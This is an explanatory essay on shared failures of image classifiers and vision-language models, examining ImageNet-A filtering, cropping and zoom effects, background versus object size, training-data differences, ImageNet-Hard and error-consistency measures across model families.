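Selecting images by errors can also mislead researchers about the cause. Wang and colleagues sorted the photographs by background and attributed the drops in accuracy to the backgrounds. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) re-examined their collection and concluded that viewpoint, scale and confusion between similar animals explain much of the drop. A search for the background on which a model does worst will tend to find one where the animals are also smaller or at odd angles.

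It is hard to tell whether ImageNet-A puts models similar to ResNet-50 at an unfair disadvantage. The new ResNet-50 scored 2.17%, almost the same as DenseNet-121, but both scores are so close to zero that any such disadvantage could have lowered ResNet-50's score only slightly.

A gentler filter avoids this problem. Le Bras and colleagues used EfficientNet-B7 to reduce ImageNet to its hardest 40%, then trained several models on the filtered images and tested them on filtered validation images. EfficientNet-B7 scored 15 points lower, and ResNet-50 19 points lower, than when they were trained on a random 40% and tested on unfiltered images. The architecture used for filtering did not have the largest drop, so filtering does not always penalize models related to the filter. The comparison is rough because the training images changed along with the test images.

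### Severity and frequency

Even if ImageNet-A measured perfectly how badly models do on the photographs in it, it wouldn't show how often people take such photographs. Consider two pools in which every image has a θ of either 0 or 0.98:

| Share of images with θ = 0.98 | Accuracy on the whole pool | Accuracy after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 90.2% | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 2% |

The filtered scores are identical, although failures are a hundred times more common in the first pool. A company deciding whether to trust a classifier would care about that difference. To measure it, researchers would need to know how many images the filter removed.

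Hendrycks and colleagues report the share of downloaded photographs that passed the basic filter only for dragonflies, where it was about 11%. This shows that ResNet-50's failures on such pictures were not rare. Its ordinary error rate on them was probably higher than 11%, since one correct answer in the 20 attempts was enough to remove a photograph.

The figure is much weaker evidence of shared failure. Hendrycks and colleagues report other models' scores only on the finished collection, so it is unclear how many of the 8,925 remaining dragonfly photographs would also have fooled DenseNet-121. If most of the errors were specific to ResNet-50, the proportion that fooled both models could be far below 11%.

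It is also unclear how many of the 8,925 were natural adversarial examples. Nobody had yet checked them by hand, so they could include wrongly labelled pictures and insects too small for anyone to recognise. The students kept about 0.1% of the original download and could have kept more. The share of dragonfly photographs that a person could recognise but that still passed the filter is therefore between 0.1% and 11%, and this range covers only one kind of insect on one website.

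A better way to estimate frequency is to count shared failures in a set that no model has filtered. Meding and colleagues did this with ImageNet's validation photographs, and found that 11.5% of them defeated at least ten of eleven very different models. This figure is close to the dragonfly figure only by coincidence, since the two percentages measure different things. It also overestimates how common natural adversarial examples are, because it includes photographs with faulty labels or several valid answers.

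## The view that cropping and scale cause much of the failure

Classifiers usually receive photographs that have been greatly shrunk and cropped at the edges. If this leaves the object only a few pixels wide, networks of very different designs may all fail to recognise it. Part of the shared cause would then be the preprocessing rather than anything the networks had learned.

The standard procedure for ImageNet classifiers, in use since AlexNet, resizes a photograph so that its shorter side is 256 pixels and keeps only the central 224×224 square. Every network that uses this procedure receives the same small square. If a photograph is 4,000 by 3,000 pixels and contains a dragonfly 300 pixels wide, resizing shrinks the picture to 341 by 256 pixels and the dragonfly to about 26. The crop then discards 43% of the resized picture, including the dragonfly if it was near the left or right edge.

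Hendrycks and colleagues point out that ImageNet's test photographs tend to be simple close-ups, so they rarely expose the problem. If the view is right, reframing a photograph should correct the error without changing the network.

Objects cut off at the edge of the crop are unlikely to explain much of the failure on ImageNet-A. The filtering process tested models on the corners of every photograph, so the collection contains few that ResNet-50 would classify correctly if the crop moved slightly to one side. Small objects are a more plausible cause.

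### 324 crops of each photograph

In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested reframing on six networks, from AlexNet to CLIP. They resized each photograph so that its shorter side was *S* pixels, divided it into a 3×3 grid, and took a 224×224 crop around the centre of each cell. They used 36 values of *S*, from 10 to 1,024, for a total of 324 crops per photograph. At the largest value, objects are four times as wide as in the standard procedure. When *S* is below 224, the picture is smaller than the crop and blank padding fills the rest.

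A photograph counted as solvable if the network labelled at least one crop of it correctly. ResNet-50 correctly labelled 75.75% of ordinary ImageNet photographs from the standard crop alone, but 96.78% were solvable. For AlexNet, the figures were 56.16% and 90.03%.

In the simplest test on ImageNet-A, enlarging each photograph and taking a single centre crop raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%, or about 1,090 more photographs classified correctly. This method requires no knowledge of what the photographs show.

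Zooming in on the centre works because ImageNet-A has a strong centre bias. Taesiri and colleagues counted the solvable photographs at each of nine zoom positions, and the share was about 25 percentage points higher at the centre than at the worst position. The gap was about 23 points on ObjectNet and only 1 to 5 points on the other datasets. The objects in ImageNet-A therefore tend to be in the middle of the picture, where the standard crop keeps them, but they may be too small. A new model could score higher on ImageNet-A by getting better at small central objects, without getting better at objects in unusual forms.

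### How much of the upper bound is luck

With 324 crops, the network has 324 chances to name the object. ImageNet-A has only 200 classes, so someone who guessed a different class each time would be certain to hit the right one. Someone who guessed at random, sometimes repeating a guess, would still succeed on about 80% of photographs:

1 − (199/200)^324 ≈ 0.80

ResNet-50's figure with 324 crops was 66.68%, which is lower than both. Overlapping crops look alike and the network often gives them the same answer, so it makes far fewer than 324 separate guesses and isn't actually worse than guessing. The number of separate guesses is unclear, so the figure is weak evidence.

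The result for 36 crops is more informative. ResNet-50 solved 55.68% of the photographs, while guessing a different class for each crop would solve 36/200, or 18%. Taesiri and colleagues used the right answers to pick these crops, repeatedly adding whichever one solved the most remaining photographs. Selecting guesses the same way would raise the 18% by only a few percentage points, because different sets of random guesses would score about the same across 7,500 photographs.

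ResNet-50 does recognise something in these crops, but 55.68% is an upper bound that nobody could reach in practice, because choosing which crop counts for each photograph requires the correct label. A deployed classifier would have to choose among up to 36 competing labels without knowing which was correct.

### Zooming without the right answer

Taesiri and colleagues also tried a method that a deployed classifier could use. The network looks at many crops, and its answer is the class that gets the highest confidence in any of them. They chose the crops using ordinary ImageNet photographs, so they did not tune the method on ImageNet-A. These are the accuracies on ImageNet-A:

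| Network | One standard crop | Zooming in | Zooming out | Nine positions at S = 224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.75% | 4.65% | 1.56% | 2.31% |
| VGG-16 | 2.69% | 11.55% | 3.33% | 4.69% |
| ResNet-18 | 1.37% | 11.68% | 2.44% | 3.41% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.21% | 16.11% | 2.79% | 3.04% |
| ViT-B/32 | 9.64% | 24.69% | 7.79% | 8.12% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 71.28% | 76.57% | 60.71% | 71.69% |

ResNet-50 was the filter model, so almost any change of framing was bound to raise its score. Zooming out or moving the crop raised it to only about 3% (last two columns), which gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. The remaining 13 or so points seem to come from zooming in.

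The other networks were not used in the filtering, and zooming in still more than doubled the score of each one trained on ImageNet. This is the best evidence for the view, because one simple change to the input helped five separately trained networks. The view has limits, though, since even with zooming ResNet-50 got 84% of the photographs wrong and ViT-B/32 got 75% wrong.

CLIP behaved differently. Zooming in on the centre alone made it less accurate, and ten standard crops helped it more than zooming did (78.25%). Taesiri and colleagues suspect that CLIP already does something like zooming internally. It may also need some background to recognise an object.

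Zooming also helped a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe, raising its ImageNet-A accuracy from 16.62% with one crop to 29.65%, so better training and zooming seem to correct partly different errors. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, however, the same zooming method lowered the original ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.75% to 73.24%.

### Cutting out the object

Li and colleagues compared stingrays and red foxes in ImageNet-A with those in ImageNet. They noticed that the backgrounds in ImageNet-A were larger relative to the animal, more cluttered and more unusual, with some stingrays lying on a shore. They also made heatmaps showing which parts of the image influenced a ResNeXt-50 on 100 random photographs. In about 70% of the errors, the highlighted area did not overlap the object.

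Li and colleagues then cropped each photograph to the box their volunteers had drawn, enlarged it to a normal input size, and ran the same networks without retraining them. Because the volunteers knew the labels, this method also relies on knowing the right answer, so they tested object detectors too. A detector produces its own boxes and labels each one, and the most confident label is taken as the answer.

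| Network | Whole photograph | Detector finds the object | Volunteers' crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 10.2% | 25.2% |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×4d) | 5.9% | 22.3% | 34.8% |
| The same with Squeeze-and-Excitation | 14.2% | 22.2% | 38.0% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1% | 45.7% | 49.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7, improved adversarial training | 44.7% | 54.0% | 59.6% |

Every network improved, and the weakest improved most. Li and colleagues conclude that classifiers fail on ImageNet-A partly because they don't locate the object before classifying it. The detectors had also trained on ImageNet pictures with bounding boxes, so some of their gain may come from the extra training.

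The volunteers' crops also suggest that the 36-crop upper bound is very generous. ResNet-50 correctly classified 25.2% of the photographs using a box drawn by a person, compared with 55.68% using the best of 36 crops. Tight boxes may remove helpful context, but much of the difference probably comes from having 36 chances rather than from better framing.

### Size or background?

Cropping to the object removes the background and makes the object larger. Li and colleagues tried to separate these effects by feeding ResNet-50 the cropped objects at close to their original size. Accuracy rose from 0 to 16.94%, which they attribute mainly to removing the background. They attribute the further rise to 25.17% mainly to enlargement. When they kept the background and enlarged the whole picture to 800×600 pixels, ResNet-50 reached only 3.91%, even after extra training at that size.

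The experiment only roughly separates the effect of background from that of object size, though its results seem to favor background. ResNet-50 accepted only certain input sizes, so some objects still grew to nearly twice their original size in the test meant to hold size constant. The experiment also doesn't show how a background causes errors. A stingray on a shore may fool a network because the shore suggests another class, which is a shortcut, or because the rocks and driftwood are distracting, and cutting away the shore removes both problems.

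The results by object size are more revealing. The first column is the longer side of the object when the whole photograph is 224 pixels across:

| Object size in pixels | Photographs | Accuracy, object cropped at about its original size | Accuracy, input size doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113–224 | 2,140 | 11.92% | 13.83% |
| 57–112 | 2,213 | 23.77% | 30.95% |
| 29–56 | 2,034 | 19.71% | 37.61% |
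| 15–28 | 868 | 7.60% | 27.53% |
| 14 or less | 118 | 0.85% | 6.78% |

For objects between 15 and 28 pixels, doubling the input size raised accuracy by 20 points with the background already removed, so size clearly matters for these photographs. But in 29% of the collection, the object spans more than half the picture, and neither cropping nor enlarging helped much. ResNet-50 still got about 86% of those images wrong after both, so cropping and scale can't be the main reason for those failures.

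Li et al. and Taesiri et al. report how many photographs each network gets right, but not how much the networks' errors overlap before and after reframing. If preprocessing is a shared cause of the errors, error consistency should fall once every network receives a well-framed object, but higher accuracy alone doesn't show that it does.

### Photographs that no crop fixes

About 2,500 of the photographs in ImageNet-A defeated ResNet-50 in all 324 crops, despite the generous scoring. On ordinary ImageNet photographs with improved labels, only 0.39% defeated every ImageNet-trained network in every crop. Taesiri and colleagues sort these into four kinds:

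- Some lack information, because the picture is dark, blurred or noisy, or something hides the object.
- Some show the object in a rare form, pose or style.
- Some are illusions, such as a shadow that looks like a staircase.
- Some show several kinds of object, and the accepted labels don't cover all of them.

Better framing can't restore a blurred object or make a rare pose familiar. These leftovers therefore have more to do with intrinsic difficulty and labelling than with scale. (The ImageNet-Hard test set collects photographs that CLIP got wrong in all 324 crops.)

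### Zooming in current models

Multimodal models, which give written answers to questions about pictures, now accept much larger images, but the services that run them still limit what the model receives. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) reports that Claude's service shrinks a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels to 2,212 by 1,659. Gemini's default setting converts any image into at most 1,120 tokens, the small units the model processes. OpenAI's default keeps the full size but rejects an image that needs more than 30,000 patches of 32×32 pixels.

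The rejections are a nearly pure case of preprocessing as a shared cause of failure. Vohra and Xu asked 601 questions about small details in large photographs and counted a rejected photograph as a wrong answer. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol both failed on the same 215 questions because the photographs were rejected before reaching either model. Cutting the photographs into tiles avoided the rejections and raised Sol's accuracy from 50.7% to 83.7%.

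Shrinking has a smaller effect. In a test with printed codes, Claude Sonnet 5.5 read letters about 4 pixels tall half the time when the picture was 1,024 pixels wide. At 8,000 pixels wide, it needed letters 12 pixels tall to do as well.

Current models can also choose their own crop, which answers the main objection to the upper bounds. In a two-step zoom, the model first names the region it needs and then receives that region cut from the original photograph. This raised Sonnet's accuracy from 72.4% to 81.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 68.1% to 83.0%. *Q-Zoom* (2026) reports that a learned zoom also raised the accuracy of an older model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 50.3% to 70.7% on V\*, a set of questions about small objects.

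Tiles must also help in some way other than undoing the shrinking. Claude received 304 of the 601 photographs at full size, and tiles still added 5.3 points for Sonnet and 12.2 for the smaller Haiku 5.5.

Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, separate the possible reasons much more cleanly than the ImageNet-A experiments did. They took errors that three open models made on shrunken images and that a zoom on the right region corrected. Then they tried parts of the zoom one at a time. The table gives the share of errors that each part fixed, with the share for a random region of the same size in brackets:

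| Model | Background blanked out | Object cropped, same size | Crop enlarged, no new detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23% (9%) | 20% (2%) | 67% (1%) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 38% (15%) | 27% (4%) | 65% (2%) |
| InternVL3-8B | 32% (15%) | 21% (2%) | 74% (2%) |

In the last column, the researchers enlarged only the pixels that the model had already received. Most of these errors therefore happened because the object covered too few tokens for the model to use the detail, not because the detail was missing.

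Here size matters more than background, whereas Li and colleagues found the opposite. One likely reason is that these questions name the object, while an ImageNet classifier must choose one label for the whole scene and may label something in the background instead. Ge and colleagues also told the models which region to enlarge. When they shrank the images most, the models' own boxes covered the target for only 19% to 62% of questions.

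Other researchers still think the background matters more than scale. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HiDe*, found that enlarging the whole image gave no stable gain, while accuracy rose steadily as they blanked out more of the background. *Zooming without Zooming* (2026) also attributes the benefit of zooming largely to less interference from the background. Ge and colleagues suggest that removing the background accounts for most of the gain when the image is near full resolution, and that enlargement matters more once a service has shrunk the image.

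Models also differ in how large an object must be for them to find it reliably. In *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) asked models to find every copy of a small symbol. Gemini 3.8 needed the symbol to be about 0.76 tokens wide, but Gemini 4 needed only 0.29, although both receive about 1,090 tokens per image. On architectural drawings, splitting the picture into enlarged views raised the share of symbols found from 62% to 90% for Gemini 3.8 and from 85% to 98% for Gemini 4. GPT-6.1 found 97% without splitting.

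## Whether different training data and methods separate the errors

If models fail together because they learned the same misleading cues, models trained on different photographs should fail on different images. But if the images themselves are hard, changing the training should have little effect on which ones models miss.

Eckhardt and Lee's formula for two models from one population extends easily to models from two populations. Let θ_A be an image's difficulty for models trained in one way, and θ_B its difficulty for models trained in another. The chance that one model of each kind misses the image is θ_A × θ_B, and averaging over all the images gives

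P(both wrong) = E[θ_A]·E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the images that are hard for one kind of model tend to be hard for the other. If both kinds have an average error rate of p, then κ between them is Cov(θ_A, θ_B) / (p(1 − p)). Suppose each kind of model has θ = 0.82 on its hardest tenth of the images and θ = 0.02 on the rest, so both kinds are 90% accurate. Then κ depends on whether they find the same images hard:

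| Overlap between the two hardest tenths | κ between the two kinds of model |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.64 |
| Half | 0.28 |
| None | −0.07 |

A κ near zero would be strong evidence against difficulty as the cause. A high κ is harder to interpret, because different training sets can contain the same cues. For example, cows mostly stand on grass in both web photographs and ImageNet.

### Equal on ImageNet, far apart on ImageNet-A

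In 2023, Taesiri and colleagues tested two models that were about equally accurate on ImageNet but had been trained very differently. ViT-B/32, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's labels, scored 75.75%, and CLIP ViT-L/14, trained on captioned web pictures, scored 75.03%. On ImageNet-A, ViT-B/32 scored 9.64% and CLIP scored 71.28%. So for at least 61% of the photographs in ImageNet-A, CLIP was right and ViT-B/32 was wrong.

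The ImageNet-A comparison is biased towards CLIP because the models used to select its images were trained on ImageNet. But CLIP also did much better on ObjectNet (66.32% against 30.89%), whose images were not selected using a model, so selection can't explain the whole gap.

The two models also differ in size. CLIP's image network has about three and a half times as many adjustable numbers, and it divides a picture into 256 patches where ViT-B/32 uses 49, which should help with small objects. SigLIP-B/16, a caption-trained model for which Bolya and colleagues report scores, is much closer to ViT-B/32 in size. DeiT-base, which learned only from ImageNet, matches SigLIP-B/16 in both size and number of patches:

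| Model | Learned from | Patches | ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet labels | 49 | 75.75% | 9.64% |
| DeiT-base | ImageNet labels | 196 | about 82% | 28.2% |
| SigLIP-B/16 | Captioned pictures | 196 | 76.2% | 45.1% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (larger) | Captioned pictures | 256 | 75.03% | 71.28% |

When the models match in size and patch size, the gap between the two kinds of training shrinks from 62 points to 17. The gap would probably be wider if the two models were also equally accurate on ImageNet, where DeiT-base is ahead. Much, but not all, of CLIP's lead therefore seems to come from its size and finer patches.

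### Where ImageNet-A stands now

By 2025, the best models had passed the estimate of roughly 90% for people. Bolya and colleagues report these scores for two families of caption-trained models, Meta's Perception Encoder and Google's SigLIP 2:

| Model | Input width in pixels | ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder, largest | 448 | 85.4% | 92.6% |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 384 | 85.0% | 90.5% |
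| Perception Encoder, middle size | 336 | 83.5% | 89.0% |
| Perception Encoder, smallest | 224 | 78.4% | 62.4% |
| SigLIP 2, small version | 224 | 78.2% | 55.0% |

Larger input images probably explain little of the difference between the top and bottom of the table. EVA-CLIP 18B, another large model, gained only 1.6 points on ImageNet-A when its input grew from 224 to 336 pixels.

The largest Perception Encoder still misses about 555 of the 7,500 photographs in ImageNet-A, and the largest SigLIP 2 misses about 710. If their errors were independent, both models would miss the same 53 or so photographs. Bolya and colleagues report only accuracies, so the real overlap is unknown, although it would be the most direct measure of how much shared failure is left.

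A model can score highly on ImageNet-A without learning from captions. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a model that learned from pictures alone. After its weights were frozen and a final layer was trained on ImageNet's labels, the model scored 86.9% on ImageNet-A. Tested the same way, SigLIP 2 scored 84.6% and Perception Encoder scored 89.0%. Training a final layer on ImageNet therefore doesn't bring back the old failures, at least in a network that has already learned from much more varied pictures.

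Size alone doesn't explain DINOv3's score either. Web-DINO, which is about the same size and also learned without captions, reached 71.6%, while the much smaller DINOv2 reached 81.7%. A very large transformer trained on billions of labelled pictures scored 83.8% under a slightly different procedure. So models can exceed 80% whether they learn from labels, captions or neither. These high scorers all learned from far more pictures than ImageNet's 1.3 million, so the amount and variety of the data seem to matter more than the training method.

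A new model can still fail as badly as older ones if it is trained the same way. In *Fast and Useful* (2026), ResNet-50s trained on 500 photographs from each of 100 ImageNet classes averaged 77.1% accuracy on ordinary photographs and 4.3% on ImageNet-A photographs of the same classes.

Researchers still routinely use ImageNet-A. *U-JEPA* (2026), for example, tests on all 7,500 photographs. But developers of the leading chat models don't seem to publish ImageNet-A scores.

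### Errors on photographs that nobody filtered

The best evidence on the central question comes from *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021), which studied 82 models on ImageNet's ordinary test photographs. Most of its comparisons used only models with 74% to 78% accuracy, which removes the usual problem that κ depends on accuracy.

They compared a ResNet-50 with models that differed from it more and more. Some differed only in their random starting values, others in training settings, architecture, training method or dataset. For each pair they calculated the error inconsistency, which is the share of photographs that exactly one of the two models gets right. For two models of equal accuracy *a*,

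κ = 1 − (error inconsistency) / (2a(1 − a))

At 76% accuracy, independent errors would give an inconsistency of about 36%, which corresponds to κ = 0. An inconsistency of 20% would give κ ≈ 0.45.

Error inconsistency rose at each step, from new starting values to new datasets, and was highest for models that differed in both dataset and training method. One such model, ALIGN, learned from web pictures with captions and scored 75.5%. The ResNet-50 scored 76.5% alone, but combining the two models' predictions gave 83.4%, which means the combination corrected at least 29% of the ResNet-50's errors.

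The errors also differed by subject. A small CLIP model was better on man-made things, while the ResNet-50 was better on nature. Models that differed only in architecture showed no such pattern. These results support the view that training affects which errors a model makes, because every model saw the same photographs and nobody had chosen them for being hard.

Models trained on different datasets often used different training methods too, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the difference in errors. Some of the difference may also come from faulty ImageNet labels. A ResNet-50 can learn to repeat these mistakes, while ALIGN names the right object and is marked wrong. The two models then appear to have different weaknesses, although they may recognize the object equally well.

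*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) uses the ImageNet-X annotations to compare which photographs are hard for each kind of model. At the same overall accuracy, CLIP models did better than other models on six of ten factors, including small objects and unusual textures, shapes and colours. They did worse on unusual poses and partly visible objects. They did about as well as the others on unusual backgrounds, so learning from captions doesn't seem to remove whatever effect backgrounds have.

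### ImageNet-Hard

ImageNet-A came from the errors of ImageNet-trained models, so it tells us little about any failures that caption-trained models share. Taesiri and colleagues built a collection from CLIP's errors instead. They searched ImageNet's test photographs and five related test sets, including ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, and kept the images that CLIP ViT-L/14 got wrong in all 324 zoomed crops of the image. They did the same with ImageNet photographs they had corrupted with noise, frost, fog, snow, extra brightness or blur, so not every image in the collection is natural.

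This search found 13,925 images. Taesiri and colleagues removed 295 that were impossible to classify, such as an all-black picture labelled "great white shark". The lead researcher flagged another 3,133 as ambiguous, students checked them, and the team dropped 2,280. They also removed 370 images from classes that overlap, such as "tub" and "bathtub". The remaining 10,980 images form ImageNet-Hard, where a model must choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

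These were some of the scores in 2023:

| Model | Type | Input width in pixels | ImageNet-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet classifier | 224 | 7.34% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet classifier | 224 | 14.74% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | ImageNet classifier | 224 | 16.57% |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet classifier | 224 | 18.52% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | ImageNet classifier | 600 | 23.20% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | ImageNet classifier with extra data | 800 | 39.00% |
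| CLIP ViT-L/14, the filter model | Caption-trained | 224 | 1.86% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, larger input | Caption-trained | 336 | 2.02% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14 | Caption-trained | 224 | 15.93% |

OpenCLIP is a family of models that other researchers trained with CLIP's method, mostly on different web images. Taesiri and colleagues tested 68 of them, and all scored below 16%. The much smaller ViT-B/32 scored higher than all of them, although caption-trained models usually outperform others by a wide margin on ImageNet-A. Each kind of model seems to do worst on the images that similar models misclassified.

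The evidence that different training data and methods separate the errors is weaker than it looks. ViT-B/32 beat the large OpenCLIP model by only 2.6 points, or about 285 images, while Taesiri and colleagues estimate that 14.7% of the labels are faulty, which would be about 1,600 images. ImageNet classifiers may also have an advantage because they learned ImageNet's labelling conventions and some of the images come from ImageNet. ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, scored slightly lower than the large OpenCLIP model, so ImageNet classifiers don't consistently do better.

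The models with the highest scores had larger inputs, which suggests that resolution matters. But EfficientNet-L2 was also trained on about 300 million images from outside ImageNet, so its 39% doesn't show the effect of resolution alone. CLIP's score hardly changed when its input size went from 224 to 336 pixels. This similarity isn't evidence of transfer between separate models, because the developers made the 336-pixel version by training the same model a little longer.

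CLIP's errors clearly transferred to the OpenCLIP models, which were not used to choose the images. The errors transferred almost as strongly to ImageNet classifiers, which score around 75% on ordinary photographs but below 20% on these images at the same input size. This suggests that many of the images are hard for both kinds of model, or have labels that no good model would give. But even AlexNet, from 2012, correctly classified about 800 images that CLIP had misclassified in every crop.

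Newer models' scores on ImageNet-Hard don't seem to be available, so it is unclear whether the models that now do well on ImageNet-A would also do well on ImageNet-Hard.

### Weaknesses of caption-trained models

Some shared failures occur because caption-trained models choose an answer by matching pictures to class names, so an ambiguous name can mislead them. *From What to How* (2025) identified more than 220 failure cases in CLIP models. Some involved a name with two meanings, such as "crane", or a compound name, such as "Egyptian cat". In others, the picture contained writing or the model had learned a misleading visual association.

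CLIP models that use the same ambiguous class name may all fail on the same pictures, even if the pictures are clear and the models were trained on entirely different photographs. An ordinary ImageNet classifier doesn't use the text of class names, so an ambiguous name can't cause its errors. Misleading visual associations affected CLIP less than they affected simple classifiers trained without captions.

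Misleading backgrounds may be another shared weakness. Wang and colleagues blame them for CLIP models' larger drops on the animal photographs, but *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that backgrounds alone can't explain the gaps for some of the models it tests. The photographs may still expose a shared weakness, but its cause is less certain.

Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested 22 models that connect pictures with language, using ImageNet-A and two other kinds of difficult picture. One kind contained misleading writing, such as a wrong label stuck to an object. The other kind came from an image generator, with a search program repeatedly altering descriptions of animals to find ones whose pictures fooled a classifier. One such description was of green dogs in clothes stretching on a foggy day.

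CLIP models scored 38.25% on the generated animals, where guessing among ten classes would give 10%. SigLIP 2, which also trains on captioned pictures, did better on nearly every test, so such training doesn't always produce CLIP's weaknesses. The generated pictures aren't natural adversarial examples and came from a search for failures, so the score doesn't measure how often such failures occur in real photographs.

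Jia and colleagues also tested "robust" CLIP models, which were trained further against pixel-altered pictures. These scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A, less than ordinary CLIP. They started from CLIP, which had learned from 400 million pictures, so varied training data doesn't guarantee a high score if later training changes which features the model uses.

### Image generators as classifiers

An ordinary classifier can succeed with any cue that separates the classes, but a model that generates images has to learn what whole objects look like. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) tested whether this difference leads to different errors.

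They turned two image generators, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, into classifiers. They added random noise to a test picture and had the generator remove it once for each possible class, guided by a prompt such as "A bad photo of a dog". The classifier's answer was the class whose reconstruction came closest to the original picture. A third generator, Parti, can instead directly calculate how probable a picture is for each prompt.

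Jaini and colleagues compared these with people and with 52 ordinary models on 17 sets of distorted or otherwise altered pictures. Ninety people had supplied 85,120 answers. The last column gives average error consistency with people:

| Model | Choices by shape rather than texture | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
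| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts per class | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| CLIP, one prompt per class | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
| ViT-22B, a very large classifier | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |

Imagen's errors were the most like people's, even though it wasn't trained as a classifier. But the best comparison in the table is between Imagen and CLIP with 80 prompts, which have the same accuracy, and their scores for similarity to people's errors differ by only 0.03. Parti and ordinary ResNet-50 are also close in accuracy, and their similarity scores differ by 0.02. Generators may fail somewhat differently from classifiers, but averages this close don't show a large difference.

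The separation looked much sharper on cue conflict images, where the ordinary classifiers' errors resembled one another and the generators' errors resembled people's. However, only answers that match the shape count as correct on these images, so a model that nearly always relies on shape will agree with people, and models that rely on texture will fail together. The result confirms that the models use different cues on these images, but it doesn't show that they would fail on different ordinary photographs.

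The two CLIP rows also show that relying on shape is different from making human-like errors. Going from one prompt to 80 changed only the wording of the class names, yet CLIP relied less on shape and its errors agreed slightly more with people's.

More recent models still make different errors from people. *LAION-C* (2025), which introduced distortions meant to be new even to models trained on web pictures, found κ between 0.15 and 0.45 for models and people. In 2026 experiments, Xu and colleagues found that people's errors agreed more with other people's than with those of almost any model. Models trained in many different ways still seem to share something that people lack.

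### Shared errors in current vision-language models

Vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures, come from many developers, so their errors might vary more than those of ImageNet classifiers. Bugaud (2026) tested this in *Hidden Clones* with 17 openly available models from eight families on three datasets, the largest of which, VQAv2, had 20,001 questions.

Bugaud calculated the correlation between each pair of models' scores on individual VQAv2 questions. If answers are scored as right or wrong and two models are equally accurate, this correlation equals κ. It averaged 0.67 within families and 0.53 between families. Models in the same family agree more, but models from different families also agree far more than chance predicts.

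The difference between 0.67 and 0.53 may overstate the effect of shared training. Only 15 of the 136 pairs were within a family, and 10 of those were pairs of Qwen2.5-VL models. Some pairs weren't independently trained. The two Molmo2 models, for example, differed only in how Bugaud worded the prompt.

Bugaud also estimated how many independent models the 17 were worth, using a formula that can be written as

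effective number = N² / (sum of r² over all pairs)

Here N is 17, *r* is the correlation between two models, and the sum counts each pair in both orders and each model with itself. The effective number of models was 2.86. The average correlations suggest that model families explain little of the drop from 17, although Bugaud emphasises them. If every pair had the between-family correlation of 0.53, the effective number would still be only 289 / 93.4 ≈ 3.1, so nearly all of the drop would remain.

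Some questions are harder than others, which could produce the correlation of 0.53 between families without any shared training. Poor questions and disputed answers could also contribute. But the families aren't fully separate. LLaVA-OneVision and Idefics3, for instance, both process images with versions of SigLIP. Bugaud didn't measure how much training data the families share, so the correlation doesn't show why they agree.

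*Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports results on MMMU, a test of college-level questions in subjects such as psychology and electronics. Error correlations were high between models with the same architecture but low between models with different architectures, and the best model varied by subject. Models may differ more in their knowledge of a subject than in their ability to recognize what a picture shows, so low correlations on MMMU don't necessarily mean that their visual errors are independent.

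Models can also share a confident wrong answer. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes 11 questions that three separately trained models all got wrong with high confidence. Changing the relevant part of the picture hardly affected their answers. The researchers attribute this to the questions and pictures, since the models process pictures with different networks. But a model that gives the same answer whatever the picture shows may be relying on the wording of the question and on what is usually true. Models that learned from similar text could then share an error without sharing any visual weakness.

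Eleven questions is also a very small number, and the researchers found them by looking for this kind of failure. One of their three tests, POPE, contains only yes-or-no questions, so two models that are both wrong must give the same answer. Agreement on a wrong answer is much stronger evidence of a common cause when there are many possible wrong answers.

### What a decisive experiment would need

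None of these comparisons varies only the training data. Meding and colleagues came close in one respect by training networks on separate halves of ImageNet, but the two halves contain the same cues. If most shovels in one half appear against snow, most in the other half do too.

A better experiment would use two training sets with no photographs in common and different known cues. One might show shovels mainly in snow, and the other mainly in gardens. Researchers would train several models on each set, with the same architecture, input size and training method, and stop each one at about 75% accuracy on the test photographs. They would need several models per set because κ between models trained on the same set is the baseline.

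If κ is as high between models trained on different sets as between models trained on the same set, the differences in cues don't matter much, and the agreement must come from the images or from something the sets still share. If it is much lower, the training data are an important cause of the agreement. Repeating the experiment on the same photographs, with captions in place of labels, would show whether the training method matters too.

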